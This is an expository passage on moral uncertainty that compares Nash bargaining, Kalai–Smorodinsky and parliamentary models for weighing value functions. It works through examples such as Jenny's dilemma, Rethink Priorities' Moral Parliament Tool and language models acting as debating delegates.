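Nash showed that the version with equal exponents is the only rule that meets four conditions. Rescaling a bargainer's utilities must not change the result, the result must lie on the Pareto frontier, bargainers in symmetrical positions must do equally well, and removing an option that was not chosen must make no difference if the disagreement point stays the same. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) reports that, without the symmetry condition, the other three allow any fixed positive exponents. The exponents could therefore be credences.

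Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed the main alternative to Nash's solution in 1975. They choose the point on the frontier where every function gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could get from any acceptable outcome. This rule ignores credences, so an agent with 99% credence in one function would choose the same compromise as an agent with 50%. Treutlein similarly objects that if two of three bargainers have the same utility function and there is one unit of gain to divide, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives their shared function half of it, while Nash's gives it two thirds.

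### How a bargain implies weights

Although Nash's rule multiplies, the point it selects also maximizes a weighted sum. Let x be the Nash solution, with a positive gain for every function, and let y be any other feasible outcome. Maximizing the product of gains is the same as maximizing its logarithm, Σ pᵢ log gᵢ. Suppose the agent replaces x with a lottery that gives y with a tiny probability t and x otherwise. The logarithm then changes by about

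t · Σ (pᵢ/gᵢ(x)) · (uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x)).

Since x is the best point available, this change cannot be positive, so

Σ (pᵢ/gᵢ(x)) · uᵢ(y) ≤ Σ (pᵢ/gᵢ(x)) · uᵢ(x).

This holds for every feasible y, so x maximizes the weighted sum in which each function's weight is its credence times a scale of one over its gain. Nash's rule thus sets the distance from the disagreement point to the bargain at 1, whereas range normalization does this for the distance from worst to best. Because Nash's scales depend on the bargain, the agent can't know them until it has seen the whole frontier and found the solution.

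This is also why units don't matter. Dividing V's numbers by ten makes its gain a tenth as large and its weight ten times as large, so V's contribution to the sum stays the same.

One can also go from the weights to the bargain. *"Near" Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima* (2020) shows that any point on the Pareto frontier is the result of some sequence of Nash bargains, given suitable bargaining powers. Bargaining therefore restricts the agent only because its credences fix those powers and something else fixes the disagreement point.

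### How much rests on the disagreement point

In the running example, the frontier consists of the lotteries between A and C. If q is the chance of A, the lottery is worth 1 + 9q on U and 100 − 80q on V. Suppose credences are equal and the disagreement point combines the worst value on each function, which is 0 on both. The Nash solution then maximizes the product (1 + 9q)(100 − 80q), which gives q = 41/72, or about 57%. This lottery is worth about 6.1 on U and 54.4 on V. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is close, with a 53% chance of A.

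The implied weight of V relative to U is 6.125/54.44, or 0.1125. This is the ratio at which A, C and every lottery between them tie, so the weights alone would not lead the agent to this particular lottery.

The solution also changes gradually with the agent's credences. A's chance is (49p − 4)/36, where p is the credence in U, so the agent chooses C for certain when p is below about 8% and A for certain when it is above about 82%. Under range normalization, the choice jumps from C to A when p passes 47%.

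If the agent can't use lotteries, it must compare the products of the gains for single options. A scores 200, B 225 and C 100, so B wins, as it did under the Borda rule. The derivation of the weights fails here because it relied on mixing in a little of y, which requires a lottery. B's gains of 9 and 25 would give V a relative weight of 0.36, and a weighted sum with that weight picks C instead of B.

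All of this assumed a disagreement point of 0 on both functions. The next table keeps the credences equal and varies only that point:

| Disagreement point | U, V | Chance of A (otherwise C) | Choice without lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst values on the menu | 0, 0 | 57% | B |
| Worst values on the frontier | 1, 20 | 50% | B |
| Random dictator | 5.5, 60 | 50% | None acceptable |
| Option D | 0, 22 | 43% | C |
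| Option E | 2, 0 | 68% | B |
| Worst values once F is added | −10, 0 | 1% | C |

The random dictator here is the even lottery between A and C that Armstrong used to set scales. It lies on the frontier, so the bargainers keep it. Both gains are then zero, and the weights, which are credence divided by gain, are undefined. If lotteries are only hypothetical, every actual option is worse than the disagreement point on some function, so the rule selects nothing.

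In the last row, the hopeless option F (worth −10 on U and 0 on V) removes almost all of A's chance. F lowers U's disagreement value, which makes even C a large gain for U, so the rule gives U less. Nash's condition about removing options allows this because it holds the disagreement point fixed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of a grant-maker whose choice among three good applications should not depend on a fourth, which proposes to inject rats with randomly selected chemicals. They take this as a reason to use the worst values on the frontier instead of the worst values on the whole menu.

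When people or firms bargain, there is often a fact about what would happen if talks failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that no such fact exists for moral theories, so they treat the disagreement point as something to choose for the sake of good results. Besides the worst values and the random dictator, the options they suggest are doing nothing and doing whatever is best on nonmoral grounds. Treutlein discusses another option, from Nash's later work, in which the bargainers choose their disagreement acts as threats. This can leave a bargainer worse off than if everyone had acted for themselves. The agent no longer needs a scale for each function but does need a disagreement point, which seems from the table to be no easier to justify.

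### Compromise and chance

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare bargaining with expected value under a *structural normalization*, which sets a function's scale using features such as its range or variance. In their simplest example, one option is worth 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, another is worth 0 and 1, and a third is worth 0.7 on both. With the worst values as the disagreement point, Nash's rule picks the third option whenever the credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. Range normalization picks it over the same interval, because the third option gives both theories equal gains and the weights implied by Nash's rule therefore equal the credences.

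The two approaches differ when no option is a good compromise. James, a donor in another of their examples, is unsure whether to relieve poverty or help animals. Each cause is far better than the other on one of his two theories, and value on each theory rises in proportion to the money given. Under a weighted sum, James should then give everything to one cause, unless the two tie. Nash's rule, with the worst values as the disagreement point, divides the money in proportion to his credences, a division many people find appealing.

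But the rule applies the logarithm to each theory's *expected* gain, so it penalizes options that are good on one theory and bad on the other but is neutral about ordinary risk. If James has 60% credence in the first theory, splitting his money 60–40 scores the same as a lottery that gives everything to the first cause with probability 60% and everything to the second otherwise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would be just as happy with the lottery, so the example supports Nash's rule less than it first seems to.

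Bargaining does better against *fanaticism*, in which a theory with a tiny credence dictates the choice because it assigns enormous stakes. Multiplying all of V's values by a million has no effect on Nash's solution. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a different route to fanaticism remains, however. Of two options a and b, where the first theory favors a and the second favors b, the rule picks b for certain if

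p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(a) − u₁(b)) / (u₁(b) − d₁)] · [(u₂(b) − d₂) / (u₂(b) − u₂(a))].

The right side can be tiny if disagreement would be terrible on the first theory. For example, if the disagreement point were worth −1,000 on U and 0 on V, an agent with only 1.2% credence in V would do C for certain. Moving from disagreement to C already gains so much on U that the further gain from moving to A matters little.

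### One decision or many

The most serious problem that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find concerns how the agent divides up its decisions. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give a million dollars either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to local homeless people. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and a commonsense theory:

| Jenny's choices | Utilitarian | Commonsense |
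|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats this as one decision, a *grand world*, Nash's rule with the worst frontier values as the disagreement point selects the second row, which follows each theory on the issue that is most important according to that theory. If she treats it as two separate decisions, or *small worlds*, each has two options that the theories rank in opposite ways. Under the rule, she then tosses a coin for each decision. The two tosses together have an expected value of 0 on both theories, while the second row has a value of 9 on both.

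In principle, Jenny could avoid this by bargaining once over a plan for her whole life, but nobody can do that. A usable rule should give roughly the same advice for part of the problem as for the whole, and a weighted sum with fixed weights does. With equal weights, letting two die gains 19 points on the commonsense theory and loses 1 on the utilitarian theory, regardless of what Jenny does with the money. But the weighted sum has this advantage only under broad normalization. If Jenny recomputes the scales for each decision, the options tie both times, and the sum gives her no guidance.

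In the 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of expected value. They count bargaining's treatment of chance and the problem of small worlds against it, judge the two approaches equal on dominated options, and leave open whether resistance to fanaticism is an advantage. The version published in 2024 is milder, concluding that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior, as quoted in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025).

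### Agents that can refuse

Treutlein views bargaining more favorably, but for separate agents. These agents have different values, live far apart in a very large universe, and can't communicate. If they reason in similar ways, one agent's decision to help others is evidence that the others will do the same, so all of them may expect to gain by cooperating. An earlier proposal was for each agent to maximize the sum of everyone's variance-normalized utilities.

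Treutlein accepts part of this proposal. When each agent's contribution to everyone's utility simply adds to the others', and the frontiers are smooth, the agents reach a Pareto-optimal result only if they all maximize the same weighted sum. Otherwise, one of them is giving up a lot on some function for a small gain on another, while someone else could make the same exchange more cheaply. The objection is to letting a normalization choose the weights, and rests on an example with two players:

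| Who departs from their own best act | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Player 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Both | −4 | 2 |

The two columns have the same variance and the same range, so normalizing by either leaves their relative weights equal. The second row then has the highest total, but it leaves player 1 worse off than no deal would, so a rational player 1 would refuse it. Nash's rule never leaves anyone below the disagreement point, and here it would leave things as they are. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the same reason why maximizing a sum does not usually count as a bargaining solution.

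The argument has force when the parties can walk away, but candidate value functions can't. An agent that gives up one point on U to gain three on V owes no compensation for the loss. If those points are comparable and the credences are equal, a weighted sum is meant to make this trade. An agent that refuses it must think that its choices should guarantee a minimum score on every function, and it then has to explain where that minimum comes from.

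### Dividing resources by credence

Kaczmarek and colleagues use property rights to define the disagreement point. They imagine a marketplace in which a representative of each moral theory owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory. The disagreement point is the outcome if the representatives make no deal and each spends its share as its theory recommends. The representatives accept only a deal that improves on this outcome for all of them, and they choose among such deals using Nash's rule with equal exponents.

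The motivation is a common intuition about giving. Suppose Jane wants to give away her fortune and has 60% credence in a theory that favors deworming pills for distant children and 40% in one that favors local soup kitchens. On each theory, the favored option does five times as much good per dollar as the other. If the theories share a scale, giving d% of the money to deworming has an expected value of 260 + 0.8d, so maximizing the weighted sum means giving everything to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should split the money 60–40. The marketplace produces this split because neither theory's representative can offer the other anything. Donors do act on this intuition. Open Philanthropy, which was set up to give away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, described dividing its money among "worldviews" that it found plausible.

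Always splitting in this way would sometimes waste the money. Suppose Jane finds two theories equally plausible: total utilitarianism, which favors funding fertility treatment, and antinatalism, which holds that creating people is wrong and favors funding contraception. Let f, c and m be the shares she gives to fertility treatment, contraception and malaria nets. Her allocation is worth 10f − 10c + 3m on total utilitarianism and −10f + 10c + 3m on antinatalism. Splitting the money evenly between fertility treatment and contraception is worth 0 on both theories, because the effects cancel out. Giving everything to malaria nets is worth 3 on both, and Nash's rule picks this option.

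Credences therefore enter through the shares rather than as exponents. This can make the division depend on how the agent counts theories, though Kaczmarek and colleagues call the difference unimportant for their purposes. Suppose two theories can divide 12 units of gain between them. With equal exponents, each gets 6. If the agent counts the first theory as two identical theories with half the credence each, their initial shares add up to the same amount as before, but the first theory's gain enters the product twice and the division becomes 8 to 4. Using credences as exponents, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version does, would prevent this.

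In many choices, the agent has nothing to divide. For these cases, Kaczmarek and colleagues make the random dictator the disagreement point and let the representatives make deals before the draw. In one example, ten giraffes are trapped in one flooding mine shaft and twenty canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns all those in the other, while blocking neither saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. One theory values all the animals equally, and the other values a canary at a quarter of a giraffe. With equal credences, the draw is worth 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither is worth 18 and 9, so the representatives agree to do that. The paper's table gives 16 and 8 instead, which leads to the same conclusion.

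Sometimes no deal is possible. An agent with 10% credence in a theory that favors pushing a man in front of a trolley, and 90% in one that forbids it, would then have a 10% chance of pushing him. The three authors disagree about whether this is acceptable. Their alternative is to do whatever the draw would most probably produce, which with two theories means following the more probable one. Here, the agent would not push. In the running example, this alternative permits both A and C at equal credences and requires A once the credence in U reaches 51%, no matter how much better C is on V.

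The proposal also limits how much a demanding theory can require. Suppose George has a little credence in a theory that requires him to give nearly all his spare money to charity, and a lot in one that makes giving optional. Maximizing expected value favors giving nearly all of it, because both theories permit that. In the marketplace, he may give only the share that belongs to the demanding theory.

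One objection is that all this assumes proportional division from the start. An account of moral uncertainty should explain why 60% credence in a theory entitles it to 60% of the money, even if that seems natural, and ownership is hard to take literally when the owners are theories. Nash's rule with credences as exponents produces the same division for James without assuming any initial shares, but only when the worst outcome on each theory is for all the money to go to the other cause.

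Another concerns the value of learning. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022), an earlier defense of the idea, describes a philanthropist with credences of 60% and 40% in two ethical theories, who expects that studying ethics would bring both to 50%. The representative of the first theory would oppose the study because it stands to lose resources. The case is slightly unfair, because a coherent agent can't expect evidence to move its credence in a known direction. But correcting this doesn't help much. If each representative expects its share to stay the same on average, and value rises in proportion to money, none of them has a reason to pay for the study, even though it might show which theory is right.

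Small worlds also remain a problem. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that an agent's options are the plans it can decide on now. Jenny can decide about both the killing and the money, so she should treat them as one choice, and under the marketplace approach she should then let two die and reduce extinction risk. This handles her case, but it makes the right answer depend on the agent's ability to plan. If she learned about the money only after deciding about the killing, she would again face separate draws.

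### Why the result is not one maximizer

Each Nash bargain maximizes some weighted sum, but the weights can differ from one decision to the next, as they do for Jenny. In the choice about killing, 1 point on the utilitarian theory trades against 19 on the commonsense theory, so tossing a coin maximizes a weighted sum only if a commonsense point counts for 1/19 of a utilitarian point. In the choice about money, the trade is reversed, and a commonsense point must count for 19 utilitarian points. Because these weights differ, Jenny misses an exchange between the two decisions that would be better on both theories. Treutlein describes the same failure for agents who maximize different sums.

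The conflict can also arise within a single problem. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) describes an arbitrator who must give one indivisible item to one of two people. Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule both select a coin toss and rank it strictly above giving the item to either person outright. An expected-utility maximizer can't rank the options this way, since a lottery is never better than its best outcome. Peitler therefore proposes a condition called *no benefit of randomization*, which requires any option that is among the best without lotteries to remain among the best when lotteries are available. The agent in the running example violates this condition because it chooses B without lotteries but prefers a mixture of A and C to B once it can randomize.

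Peitler rejects the defense that the toss is fair, granting that people may value a public toss as a procedure, that a toss is a sensible way to break ties, and that it restrains a biased arbitrator, but arguing that none of these gives an unbiased arbitrator a reason to prefer a secret toss. The defense is even weaker for value functions because, unlike people, they cannot care how a decision is made.

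No benefit of randomization, combined with five conditions that are more familiar, leads to a sum of the value functions, each scaled so that the disagreement point is 0 and the best available outcome is 1. This is range normalization with the disagreement point in place of the worst option. If the disagreement point is 0 on both functions and the credences are equal, the rule picks A, as range normalization did. Unequal fixed weights, which an agent could take from its credences, require two further conditions, continuity and independence. Peitler's rule behaves like an expected-utility maximizer within each problem, but its ranking can differ between problems, so its weights can still change from one decision to the next.

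An agent could avoid such changes by bargaining once over complete plans and then keeping the implied weights. It would also have to keep the plan, because the weights may leave ties, as they do between A and C. Treutlein gives a case in which two players share the right weights, but many acts tie for each of them. Both players would gain 1 under the bargain, but if they pick different tied acts without coordinating, one can gain 2.5 while the other loses 0.5.

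## A parliament of value functions

The *parliamentary model* describes a negotiation and leaves the result to imaginary negotiators, whereas Nash's rule gives the result as a formula. Nick Bostrom proposed the model in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), while working on the problem with Toby Ord. Each moral theory gets delegates in a parliament in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates bargain for one another's support on various issues and then vote, and the agent does what the parliament decides.

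In Bostrom's example, an agent has 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The egoist delegates win most votes, but the utilitarian delegates can give way on minor issues in return for support on the few that matter most to them. The agent might then donate some income to research on threats to humanity's survival and otherwise live selfishly. Nobody has to compare egoistic value with utilitarian value, because each delegate judges a deal by only one theory. Bostrom called the model a metaphor that seemed roughly right, and left many of its rules open.

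### A lottery that never takes place

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) specifies some of these rules. Suppose there are 100 delegates, one for each percentage point of credence. Before voting, they can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, introduce new options, or agree to support a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote on each motion. Under *proportional chances voting*, an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This differs from a random dictator because delegates may have agreed to vote for a compromise.

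Under simple majority rule, a theory with 51% credence wins every vote, so its delegates have no reason to concede anything. Proportional chances voting gives even a large majority a reason to win over a small minority, because every vote changes the odds of winning.

The delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, but the agent then takes the option with the most votes. Bostrom proposed this to avoid the drawbacks of randomizing. Newberry and Ord add that a real lottery would sometimes pick an option that almost every delegate opposed. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but these delegates are imaginary, so the agent can stipulate that they don't.

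In the running example, this procedure gives the same result as majority rule. The lottery between A and C is already on the Pareto frontier, so the delegates have no deal to make, and the agent follows the more probable function. A weighted sum gives the same choices if a point of V is worth 0.1125 points of U, the ratio at which A and C tie.

Suppose there is another option, worth 9 on U and 90 on V. With equal credences, the lottery between A and C is worth 5.5 on U and 60 on V, so both sides gain by voting for the new option. Both sides gain whenever the credence in U is between 12.5% and about 89%. Under majority rule, U's delegates would insist on A as soon as they held 51 seats.

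The deal has to be binding, because even if all 100 delegates have promised to support the compromise, any one of U's delegates can still gain 0.01 points of U by voting for A instead, which lowers V by 0.7 points. If everyone reasons this way, the deal fails.

Newberry and Ord see it as an advantage of the model that some parliaments can choose compromises, such as B, that a weighted sum never ranks first. Their preferred voting rule does not choose such compromises when two theories face a single decision. If the two sides make no deal, the result is a lottery between their favorites, which lies on the straight line between those two options. Any option that both sides prefer to the lottery must lie above that line, and B lies below it.

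### What a vote trade implies about weights

The model is more distinctive when there are several issues. Suppose an agent has 60% credence in a theory that counts only human welfare and 40% in one that counts only animal welfare. It has to decide whether to fund a clinic or an animal shelter, and whether a canteen should serve meat or vegetarian food:

| Decision | Human welfare | Animal welfare |
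|---|---|---|
| Clinic or shelter | Clinic better by 10 | Shelter better by 2 |
| Meat or vegetarian food | Meat better by 1 | Vegetarian better by 8 |

Losing both votes counts as 0 on each theory. Without a trade, the delegates expect 60% of 11 points, or 6.6, on human welfare and 40% of 10 points, or 4, on animal welfare. If the animal-welfare delegates vote for the clinic in return for the others' votes for vegetarian food, both win unanimously, which is worth 10 on human welfare and 8 on animal welfare. Majority rule would give 11 on human welfare and 0 on animal welfare.

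A weighted sum makes the same two choices if the ratio of the weight on animal welfare to the weight on human welfare is between 1/8 and 5. Below 1/8, the agent would serve meat, and above 5 it would fund the shelter. With credences of 60% in human welfare and 40% in animal welfare, a point of animal welfare must be worth between about 0.19 and 7.5 points of human welfare to stay in this range.

Both sides gain from the full trade whenever the credence in the human-welfare theory is between 20% and about 91%. The weighted sum picks the clinic and vegetarian food for exactly those credences if the 8 points of animal welfare that one side gets from the trade are worth as much as the 10 points of human welfare that the other side gets. Vote trading thus implicitly normalizes the two theories by giving equal value to each side's winning the issue it cares about most.

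With more issues, the weights depend on which deal the delegates choose. Suppose they must also decide on a road, which would raise human welfare by 5 and lower animal welfare by 4. Without trades, they expect 9.6 on human welfare and 5.6 on animal welfare. Adding the road to the earlier trade would give 15 and 8, while rejecting it would give 10 and 12. Both deals are better than no deal on both measures, but the first implies a relative weight for animal welfare below 1.25 and the second a weight above 1.25. Saying only that the delegates bargain doesn't determine which deal they choose, though adding a rule such as Nash's could.

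### When the real count undoes the bargain

Because the delegates are wrong about how their votes will count, some can accept a deal that looks good to them but leaves them worse off. Suppose the animal-welfare theory has only 5% of the credence, and the parliament faces only the first two decisions. The human-welfare delegates now expect 10.45 points without a trade, so they refuse the full trade, which would give them 10.

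They would still give up something for the animal-welfare delegates' five votes on the clinic, which are worth half a point to them. They lose a hundredth of a point for each canteen vote they give up, so they can offer up to 49 and still gain. If the two sides agree on 25, vegetarian food gets 30 votes and loses. The animal-welfare delegates have traded their clinic votes for a 30% chance of winning that does not exist, because they needed at least 46 votes from the other side to win. A commenter in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a forum thread on making the model precise, raised the related worry that a small minority might never get its way on some issues and never know it.

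The pretended lottery also makes the model vulnerable to splitting theories. Newberry and Ord use such a case against simply following the most probable theory. An agent has 10% credence in egoism and splits the other 90% equally among ten versions of utilitarianism, so egoism is the most probable single theory. They argue that the split makes no difference in a parliament if the ten versions agree about the decision, because their 90 delegates vote the same way.

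But suppose each version favors a slightly different option. Each option is worth 1 on the version that favors it, 0.99 on the other nine versions and 0 on egoism. The egoists' option is worth 0 on all ten versions. If everyone votes for their favorite, each group of utilitarians expects about 0.892 from the lottery. If all 90 utilitarians supported one of the ten options, the groups that favored the other nine would expect only 0.891. Those groups therefore have no reason to unite, the egoists' option wins with ten votes to nine for each of the others, and the agent does something that is worthless on theories in which it has 90% credence. Telling the delegates the real rule would give the utilitarians a reason to unite, but it would also give any majority complete control again.

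### What would Kira's parliament order?

Newberry and Ord apply their version to Kira, who is choosing dinner. Pork pie is best for her own welfare, linguine with clams is second and lentil curry is last. Her credence is divided among four theories:

| Theory | Delegates | Favorite |
|---|---|---|
| Only humans count | 40 | Pork pie |
| Humans and other vertebrates count | 30 | Linguine |
| All animals count, including clams | 10 | Curry |
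| Eating pork is always wrong | 20 | Linguine or curry |

The most probable theory favors pork pie, and linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

This result is hard to get from their rules. Curry is the worst of the three dinners on the human-only theory, so that theory's 40 delegates would be worse off under any deal that guarantees curry. The vertebrate delegates also prefer linguine to curry, since clams don't count on their theory. In total, 70 delegates rank linguine above curry and ten rank curry above linguine. Even if all 20 delegates who only oppose pork vote for curry, it gets 30 votes against 40 for pork pie. The ten who favor curry could win more votes with concessions on other motions, but dinner is the only motion in this example.

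### Stakes and the agenda

The thread describes an even simpler case with the same difficulty. Option A is vastly worse than option B on one theory, but a tiny bit better on another that is slightly more probable. If this is the only decision, the delegates have nothing to trade, so A wins.

One commenter suggests adding dummy bills, which the delegates believe are real. In the earlier example, suppose the canteen is the only real decision. At 60% credence in the human-welfare theory, the agent serves meat. If someone adds a dummy bill about the clinic and the shelter, the delegates make the same trade as before, and the agent serves vegetarian food. Whoever writes the dummy bills can therefore determine the real decision.

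Another suggestion is to have the delegates bargain before they know which decisions will arise. They would agree on one rule for all decisions and could give up minor issues in return for major ones. This is more promising, but if the agreed rule is a weighted sum, it amounts to a broad normalization, and the delegates need some view about which decisions are likely.

Newberry and Ord leave the agenda to common sense, convening the parliament for decisions with serious moral stakes and fairly clear options. They acknowledge that narrow agendas can lead to cyclic choices, as narrow normalization did, and to results that are worse on every theory, as in Jenny's case. A single agenda for a whole life would avoid these problems but be unworkable. They reply that avoiding fanaticism may require some such defect, citing Nick Beckstead's result that, under ordinary uncertainty, every approach is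 either reckless about tiny chances of huge gains, too timid about taking risks, or intransitive.

### Threats and hard bargaining

The delegates also need rules of conduct. Suppose the agent has 60% credence in U and 40% in V, and its options include F, worth −10 on U and 0 on V. Without threats, A wins by 60 votes to 40. But V's delegates could threaten to vote for F instead of C, which would cut the expected value on U from 6.4 to 2. To avoid this, U's delegates would accept a deal that gave C up to 88 of the 100 votes, and the agent would then do C.

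Bostrom, in a comment that the thread reproduces, wants to rule out blackmail but has no full specification of what counts as blackmail. Newberry and Ord suggest that the agent could also stipulate that delegates vote honestly, since nearly all voting systems sometimes reward dishonest voting. Requiring honest votes is easy enough when each delegate just reports a ranking. But when delegates can make deals, they are meant to vote for things other than their favorites, so the model needs rules for which promises and refusals are legitimate.

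In *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, Davis (2025) asks how hard the delegates should bargain. The analogy with parliaments does not settle whether a theory that demands all the agent's resources is more like a coalition partner holding out for a good deal or a terrorist who refuses every compromise.

Newberry and Ord accept that specifying the ideal moral parliament may be about as hard as solving the problem of ideal government. They also show that other methods are equivalent to parliaments with suitable rules. If the largest party has absolute power, the agent follows the most probable theory. If delegates honestly score each option and the highest total wins, the agent maximizes a weighted sum. If each delegate's scores must also run from 0 to 1, the method is range normalization. The parliament is a useful way to compare methods,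 but it gives no reason to prefer one set of weights until someone has chosen its rules.

### The Moral Parliament Tool

Rethink Priorities, a research organization that studies how to do the most good, has built the Moral Parliament Tool, which lets donors try different rules. The tool represents a *worldview* by how much importance it gives to different beneficiaries, present and future individuals, different kinds of value, avoiding harm as opposed to doing good, and risk. It includes 19 imaginary charitable projects. A project's value under a worldview depends on the size of its effects and how much importance the worldview gives to those kinds of effects. Users fill the parliament with delegates for the worldviews they find plausible and choose a rule for dividing the money.

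Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues list eight rules in *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*: three kinds of voting, two kinds of bargaining, and three others, including maximizing expected value. Proportional chances voting is not among them, so the tool is more a test of how much the choice of rule matters than of Newberry and Ord's proposal.

Rethink Priorities filled one parliament using a 2019 survey of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible. About two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. They considered nine projects, three each on global health, animal welfare and global catastrophes:

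| Rule | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| Follow the most probable worldview | Preventing global catastrophes |
| Maximize expected value | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare alone |
| Approval voting | Spread across causes, with little for standard global health projects |
| Budget shares by credence, or Nash bargaining | Spread most widely |

Some of these differences come from how the tool applies the rules. Under ranked-choice voting, delegates vote on projects instead of divisions of the money, so one project always gets everything. The runs also used the assumption that each extra dollar given to a project does less good than the last, which favors spreading the money across projects, but Rethink Priorities found the same general pattern without that assumption.

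Another test changed a project's assumed effects instead of the aggregation rule. The Cassandra Fund, an imaginary project that warns the public about threats to humanity's survival, did poorly in a parliament with equal numbers of delegates for every worldview. When Rethink Priorities made the project's effects ten times as large, the project did well under expected value and Nash bargaining, but not under approval voting. Changing the units of a whole value function doesn't affect the result of Nash bargaining, but here only one project had changed, so its value relative to the others rose on many worldviews.

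Davis used the tool to vary the rule while holding the credences and the facts fixed. Depending on the rule, at least 75% of the money could go to global health, to animal welfare or to preventing catastrophes. Adding a tenth project, on cruel methods of pest control, changed the division substantially under the Borda rule but only slightly under the others. Davis concludes that the method of combining worldviews may matter more than the credences in them, especially when no worldview has a high credence. The exact figures are less reliable, because Rethink Priorities' own researchers found it hard to agree on how to score the worldviews and projects.

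The rules also contain arbitrary settings. In approval voting, for example, a delegate approves of any division that comes close enough to the best one on its worldview, and Davis sees no natural cutoff for how close is enough. Rethink Priorities has since launched a Cross-Cause Fund, which takes a weighted average of the recommendations of nine methods over 14 worldviews. This avoids relying on a single method, but somebody has to choose the weights on the methods.

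### Delegates played by language models

Language models can also play the delegates and argue in words. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) describes a system called ADEPT that assembles a panel of personas, among them a deontologist, a consequentialist and a disability rights advocate, to debate which patients should get scarce ventilators. The personas make opening statements, reply to one another and vote by secret ballot. If each persona has one vote, choosing the panel takes the place of setting the credences. An agent could match the panel to its credences, but it would still have to trust that the debate doesn't favor some theories over others.

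*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. In the study, models rated how acceptable a decision in a moral dilemma was, on a scale from 1 to 7, either alone or after a discussion that aimed at consensus. Each model also gave a private rating after the discussion. The groups' judgments were more utilitarian than the average of their members' individual judgments. In a parliament of such models, utilitarianism could therefore gain influence without any increase in the agent's credence in it.

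## Weights from shared comparisons and direct judgement

A parliament sets the weights through its rules and a normalization sets them through the statistic it equalizes, so in both cases the weights come from outside the value functions. But a value function usually comes with an account of what is good and why, and two such accounts can overlap. An agent may then be able to discover how the functions compare, instead of stipulating it, by finding a difference in value that is the same on both and using it as the common unit.

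MacAskill and colleagues give an easy case. One form of utilitarianism counts only humans, and another also counts animals, at half the value of a human:

| Outcome | Only humans count | Animals count too |
|---|---|---|
| No humans, no animals | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 |
| 100 humans, 800 animals | 100 | 500 |

On both views, human lives are good for the same reasons, so it is natural to give them the same value on each, as the table does. Range normalization would change the last column to 0, 20 and 100. An agent that came to believe that animals count would then also have to believe that human lives matter only a fifth as much as it had thought.

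Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, describes Clara, who is sure that pleasure is good and gives probability 1 − p to beauty being good as well. On the theory that values both, some amount of beauty is exactly as good as one unit of pleasure. Tarsney calls that amount an aestheton and the unit of pleasure a hedon. Clara can then rank her options by

hedons + (1 − p) · aesthetons,

because pleasure counts on either theory and beauty on only one of them.

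A third theory can also link two theories that have nothing in common. Suppose Abel thinks that pleasure alone might be good, or achievement alone, or both. He is sure that, if both are good, the achievement in one option is worth twice the pleasure in another. He can use the same ratio to compare the pleasure-only theory with the achievement-only theory.

Such links can conflict. Suppose a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge on one theory, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty on another, and a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure on a third. Together, these links imply that a unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney would require the agent to have some belief that explains why the value of one of these goods changes between theories. MacAskill and colleagues object that this begs the question, since a skeptic denies that the agent needs any such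 belief.

It is not enough either that two theories call the same thing good. Clara might think that if only pleasure is good, this is an objective fact, but that if other things are good too, this is only because people happen to value them. As Tarsney grants, she would then have no obvious reason to think that a hedon is worth the same on both theories.

### Finding the right anchor

The philosopher Andrew Sepielli proposed, but later withdrew, a way to find shared differences from the numbers alone. If two theories agree on the ratio between two differences in value, the agent should treat each difference as equal in size across the two theories. MacAskill and colleagues show that this leads to contradictions. Suppose Annie and Betty are both 16, and each will live nine more years if someone saves her. Utilitarianism values a life by its length, while a simple form of prioritarianism,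 which gives more weight to benefits for people who have less, values it by the square root of its length. On both theories, saving the second person adds as much value as saving the first. Each rescue adds 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism, so one prioritarian point should equal nine utilitarian points. But if Annie and Betty are both 64, each rescue adds √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on prioritarianism, so one prioritarian point should equal about 16.5 utilitarian points.

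In the running example, U and V rank four pairs of options in the same order, and any of these pairs could serve as the anchor. With equal credences, the results are:

| Difference treated as equal | On U | On V | V's relative weight | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over E | 8 | 20 | 0.40 | C |
| B over D | 9 | 3 | 3.00 | C |
| B over E | 7 | 25 | 0.28 | C |
| C over D | 1 | 78 | 0.01 | A |

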